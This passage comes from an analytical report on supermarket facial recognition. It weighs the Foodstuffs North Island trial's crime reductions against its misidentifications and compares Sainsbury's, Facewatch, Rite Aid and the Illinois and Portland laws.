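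Barker, Scarlatti's director, attributed about half the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. Staff approached someone after roughly half of the 1,742 alerts. If about 870 approaches prevented about 50 events, staff made about 17 approaches for each event prevented.

Webster accepted that the system had reduced harm, especially serious violence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) nevertheless advised treating the results with "a degree of caution", because the developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. Webster had proposed the trial and commented on its safeguards, so he was not a complete outsider. Sagen adds that Foodstuffs supervised the Office's interviews with store staff.

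### Scans, alerts and the wrong people

The cameras made 225,972,004 scans during the trial, or about 42,000 per store per day. That is far more than a supermarket has customers, so the system must have scanned most visitors many times. It sent 1,742 alerts, about one per store every three days, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them.

On those figures, at most about 69% of alerts were correct, unless staff failed to confirm some correct ones. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* describes the system's alert threshold as a 90% "likelihood of the images matching", later raised to 92.5%. If the threshold were a likelihood, at least 90% of alerts should have been correct. Foodstuffs said that it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time", which fits the share of approaches that reached the right person but not the share of alerts that were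 correct.

The number of known mistakes rose each time somebody counted again.

| Count | Possible mistakes | Share of about 870 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs, September 2024 | 1 misidentification, and 4 people whose identity staff established after speaking to them | 1 in 175 |
| Scarlatti's final report | 9 wrong people approached, 2 of them asked to leave | 1 in 97 |
| Inquiry report, as cited by Sagen | Up to 13 failures of the checking process | 1 in 67 |
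| The same, with every unclear record added | Up to 117 | 1 in 7 |

O'Shea calculated the first rate after pointing out that Foodstuffs had divided its single admitted mistake by all the alerts, including those nobody acted on. The last row is an upper limit because Sagen treats all 117 cases as failures, although many were probably correct alerts with bad notes. In 31 of the unclear cases, staff had approached someone but not recorded whether the person matched. In another 70, the notes showed neither whether the person matched nor whether staff approached them. Even in a trial that a regulator was monitoring, the stores' records could not show whether one approach in a hundred was wrong or many more.

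In the best-known mistake, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua banned a Māori woman even though she had shown them identification. She took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

Nobody knows whether the other people were also disproportionately Māori, because Foodstuffs collected no ethnicity data, citing privacy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner had promised to review the effect on Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers. With only nine known cases, even complete ethnicity records would have shown little, but they would have been a start. The Māori data ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru suggested that staff could have recorded people's apparent ethnicity without asking them.

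Foodstuffs blamed all nine cases on a failure in the human process. Staff did make the final mistake, but each case presumably began when the software flagged the wrong person. According to Sagen, the evaluator also judged that face matching most likely made false approaches more common, because staff approached more people overall.

Scarlatti thought the benefits outweighed this risk. By its figures, the system prevented about 11 serious events for each time staff wrongly approached someone, and 50 for each innocent person told to leave. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the figures are right, though most of the benefit goes to staff and the harm falls on innocent shoppers.

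### Which safeguards made the difference

Foodstuffs had nearly all its safeguards in place from the start and applied them in every trial store, so the trial can't isolate the effect of any one of them. However, the data contain signs that some of them had an effect.

| Safeguard | What it could reduce | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting unmatched faces | Stored data, but not scans or mistakes | 99.999% deleted within a minute |
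| Listing only people linked to serious harm, and nobody under 18 or thought vulnerable | Listing errors and the number of alerts | About 70 alerts per store in seven months |
| Keeping each store's watchlist separate | False alerts, and the reach of a listing error | A person listed by mistake could still use other branches |
| Raising the threshold from 90% to 92.5% | False alerts | Published totals do not separate alerts before and after |
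| Requiring two trained employees to confirm each match | Wrongful confrontations | 534 alerts unconfirmed; up to 13 known failures |
| Signs at entrances and inside | Ignorance of the cameras | 67% of surveyed customers knew about them |

The two-person check probably prevented the most confrontations. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong and staff missed 13 others, they let through only about 2% of wrong alerts, while passport officers in a laboratory test accepted 14% of wrong matches. The 2% is a best case because staff took no action on about a quarter of alerts and may not have looked at some of them, and because a wrongly identified customer who left without arguing would be logged as a confirmed match. Some of the 13 failures happened because staff approached a person before two of them had checked.

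*Facing the future*, a summary by the law firm Simpson Grierson, reports that Foodstuffs raised its match threshold after two misidentifications. Earlier testing might have prevented at least one of them. The inquiry found that a poor watchlist picture was one of four causes of a serious misidentification, and that Foodstuffs should have checked for such pictures before it switched the system on. Rite Aid also had poor pictures on its watchlist. Foodstuffs changed its settings and retrained staff within months, but Rite Aid left the Bronx picture on its list.

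Other protections mainly limited what the company could do with data. Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, another law firm's note, reports that the stores deleted matched images by midnight if staff took no action. Only authorised employees could use the system, and nobody could use the images to train software. These rules would matter a lot after a data breach, but they cannot stop an employee from approaching the wrong woman in Rotorua.

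The signs worked better than one might expect. Two thirds of surveyed customers knew about the cameras, though a third still did not after months of news coverage. Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales and took this to mean that few customers had gone elsewhere. But customers who don't know about a camera won't avoid it, and those who do know may have few other places to shop, because two companies dominate New Zealand's grocery trade. Foodstuffs said nine out of ten surveyed customers at the trial stores did not mind the system. According to Sagen, the inquiry noted that a majority would in principle prefer more security staff.

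### What happened after the trial

All 25 stores kept their cameras on when the trial ended, before the evaluator or the Commissioner had reported. In June 2025 Webster found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act, because the safeguards had reduced the intrusion from a high level to an acceptable one. He wanted changes before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or extended it. These included reviewing the threshold, keeping ordinary shoplifters off the watchlist, and monitoring whether skin tone affected accuracy and how staff responded.

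In October 2025 the North Island system was still in 25 supermarkets, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs expands NZ facial recognition trial, targets retail crime*. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the rules as of August this year. The threshold is now 93%, and two employees must approve each enrolment and each match. Every three months the stores review their lists and delete pictures that cause too many false alerts. People whom staff misidentify can choose a process based on *tikanga*, Māori custom.

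Most of Webster's conditions seem to remain in place. A person can be listed for theft only if the goods are "high-value". But the rule on damage to products has no minimum value, so a manager could in theory list someone who deliberately broke a jar of jam.

Scarlatti, which has continued to measure the effect, estimates that the system had prevented about 369 serious incidents by early July 2026. It also estimates that since the trial began the system has reduced serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of bans by 31%. If 115 of the prevented incidents belong to the trial, the system prevented about 16 a month during the trial and 11 or 12 a month afterwards. Offenders may have got used to the cameras, as Sagen predicted, or the first months may have looked unusually good by chance. Foodstuffs does not report alongside these figures how many people its staff have wrongly approached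 since the trial.

Other retailers took less care. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate co-operative, tried face matching in three Christchurch stores from October 2025 to January 2026. It reported 531 confirmed matches with no misidentifications or false positives, and added a fourth store. At the North Island's rate of nine known mistakes per 1,208 confirmed matches, it should have made about four mistakes. Having no false positives is even less likely, since almost a third of the North Island's alerts went unconfirmed. The company may have counted only the mistakes that remained after staff checks.

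Bunnings began using facial recognition in two Hamilton stores in mid-April 2026 and extended it to another 32 North Island stores about a month later, according to B2B News' *Bunnings rolls out facial recognition across North Island stores* (2026). A month in two stores is enough to check whether the cameras work and staff follow the training, but far too little to measure a 16% change in violence.

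### Sainsbury's figures

Sainsbury's has a more impressive result but much weaker evidence for it. Its trial began in September 2025 in two shops, in south-east London and Bath. The company's *Purpose in action* reports that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46%, and that 92% of offenders did not return.

Sainsbury's counted the incidents itself and gives no figures for similar shops without cameras. *Sainsbury's rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the 46% fall is in recorded incidents, so it also depends on how diligently staff recorded them before and after the cameras arrived. Two shops over about four months is a small sample. Serious incidents at Foodstuffs fell by almost as much in one quarter, mostly in stores without cameras. Sainsbury's also combined theft with violence, so even if the fall is real,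 it could be almost entirely a fall in theft.

The 92% figure is even harder to interpret because Sainsbury's does not estimate what share of thieves would have stayed away anyway. Anyone staff enrolled in the last week of the trial had only a few days to return. The system counts only the returns it recognises, so it would count a thief who came back in a mask as having stayed away. Other thieves may have moved to shops nearby. By July, when Biometric Update reported a similar figure of more than 90%, the system had been running for longer, but the other problems remained.

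A retailer could measure the missing baseline by running the cameras for several weeks without acting on alerts and counting how many people on the watchlist came back. Sainsbury's could still do this in some of the shops it has yet to equip. Staff would get no warnings, which would be hard to defend for people with a history of violence but not for thieves with no such history.

A business with 23 stores told Biometric Update in 2023 that Facewatch had saved it £50,000 since 2020. That is less than £2,200 per store over about three years, which doesn't suggest a large fall in shoplifting.

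Wrongful confrontations at Sainsbury's began early. Its Elephant and Castle shop was one of five in London that received the facial recognition system in January 2026. Staff there ejected Warren Rajah on 27 January, days after the company announced its trial results. Retail Systems' *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets* reports that the company continued its rollout despite the criticism that followed.

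### Whether Illinois and Portland kept the cameras out

No safeguard in the New Zealand trial reduced the number of people scanned in a store that used the system. Only keeping the cameras out of stores can do that. The clearest attempts are Illinois's law, which lets people sue for damages, and a ban in Portland, Oregon.

Companies have withheld products from Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognises its owners' faces. Google sold its Nest home cameras there without the feature that recognises familiar faces. When Amazon launched a similar feature for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it excluded Illinois, Texas and Portland. The exclusion of Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, suggests that companies also respond to the threat of one large public penalty.

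These are consumer gadgets, however. The best example involving shops is the face-search service Clearview AI. In 2020, while facing suits under the Illinois Act, the company told a court that it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers everywhere and all its customers in Illinois. A 2022 settlement permanently barred it from giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. Illinois law therefore removed the tool even from retailers in states without such a law, so they could no longer use its searches to accuse people.

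There is much less evidence about live watchlists. Shoppers have sued Home Depot and Target over cameras in Illinois, but the allegations do not prove that the cameras recognised anyone. If they did, the threat of damages did not deter two of the country's largest retailers. No public register shows which American shops use face matching, so nobody can compare Illinois with its neighbours. The law may have kept many shops from buying a system, or it may have led some to hide theirs.

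Portland's ban, which passed in September 2020 and took effect in January 2021, prohibits private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, with narrow exceptions such as unlocking one's own phone. A person harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per day of the violation or for actual losses, whichever is higher. A shop that scanned customers for a year could owe one person $365,000, compared with at most $5,000 for a reckless collection in Illinois.

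Before the ban, the convenience store chain Jacksons used face recognition at the door of at least one Portland shop. Few other local shops were known to use it, and nobody appears to have counted how many stopped or decided not to start because of the ban. Amazon's decision on Ring is better evidence that the ban affects companies. That decision went further than the ban seems to require, because a private house is not a place open to the public.

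A ban also prevents any good the system would have done. If the New Zealand estimate is right and would hold in Portland, a ban could leave a busy supermarket there with perhaps seven more serious incidents a year, most of them verbal abuse or disorder. It would also keep the store's customers from being scanned or falsely matched. Many people would accept that trade-off, though a cashier in the most violent store might not.

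### Orders, advice and conditions

The Rite Aid order has the most detailed safeguards of any remedy so far, but it came after the company had stopped using facial recognition, so it could not prevent any false alerts in Rite Aid's stores. Other retailers may have copied the conditions, but no law required them to.

Exposure and investigation stopped scanning sooner than orders did. Rite Aid stopped when press coverage was approaching, and Canadian Tire's dealers removed their systems after they learned of an inquiry. Bunnings kept its Australian cameras off while the regulator investigated. In each case, scanning stopped before anyone had ruled on the law. Tenants in Brooklyn were better protected, because their landlord needed permission first and gave up before he had scanned anyone.

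In Britain, the ICO closed its investigation of Facewatch in 2023 with advice and no penalty, while the system was still running. An ICO official told the Times that Facewatch had changed its system by adding signs, sharing data on fewer offenders and sending fewer alerts, according to Biometric Update. These were the right changes, but Facewatch's alerts doubled from 2024 to 2025 as its business grew.

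Mistakes also continued. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition QA briefing* (2026) reports that a shop wrongly put Danielle Horan on the watchlist and that staff twice ejected her. It also reports that Home Bargains falsely accused a 64-year-old woman of stealing less than £1 worth of paracetamol, and that she ended up on the watchlist. Facewatch had told the ICO it was concentrating on repeat and significant offenders. Unless the shop had also accused her of earlier thefts, her entry should not have met that standard.

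Facewatch has since obtained certificates for its AI management, information security and security design. An auditor who checks whether a company has a procedure for reviewing reports may never see the report about the paracetamol. To learn whether the procedure works, somebody has to compare a sample of entries with the recordings and till receipts.

New Zealand's regulator set conditions before the trial and monitored it, which gave the regulator a chance to correct mistakes while they could still affect customers. The intervention also produced nearly all the figures needed to judge the results. It was weaker after the trial, because Foodstuffs kept using the system without waiting for the findings, and later adopters in the country did not have to run a similar trial. Foodstuffs had also agreed to the trial and wanted the regulator's approval, so it had a reason to behave well. Conditions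 might achieve less with a company like Rite Aid, which did not enforce its own rules on picture quality.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

Comparing countries by their number of known victims would be misleading. Britain has many more published cases than New Zealand, but it also has thousands of stores using face matching. When alerts double, wrongful approaches will roughly double even if each shop is as careful as before. A company can also halve its error rate and still produce more victims if it uses the system in three times as many shops.

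The undercount might be large. If Facewatch's customers approached the wrong person at a tenth of the New Zealand trial's known rate per alert, they would have done so about 270 times in 2025, but Big Brother Watch heard from 21 people in the year to May 2026. The comparison is crude, because Facewatch's analysts review many matches before the shops see them, and because Facewatch shares its watchlists, which Foodstuffs did not do in the trial. Even so, 21 complaints are compatible with a very low error rate and with hundreds of victims.

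The companies rarely have better numbers. Rite Aid's staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, and even the supervised New Zealand stores had more than a hundred unclear records. Managers also have a reason not to start logging errors properly, because doing so will make their shop appear to get worse.

Complaints won't fill the gap either. If a guard follows an innocent shopper around the store, she may think it is because of her clothes or skin colour, and she would have no reason to report a fault in software she has never heard of.
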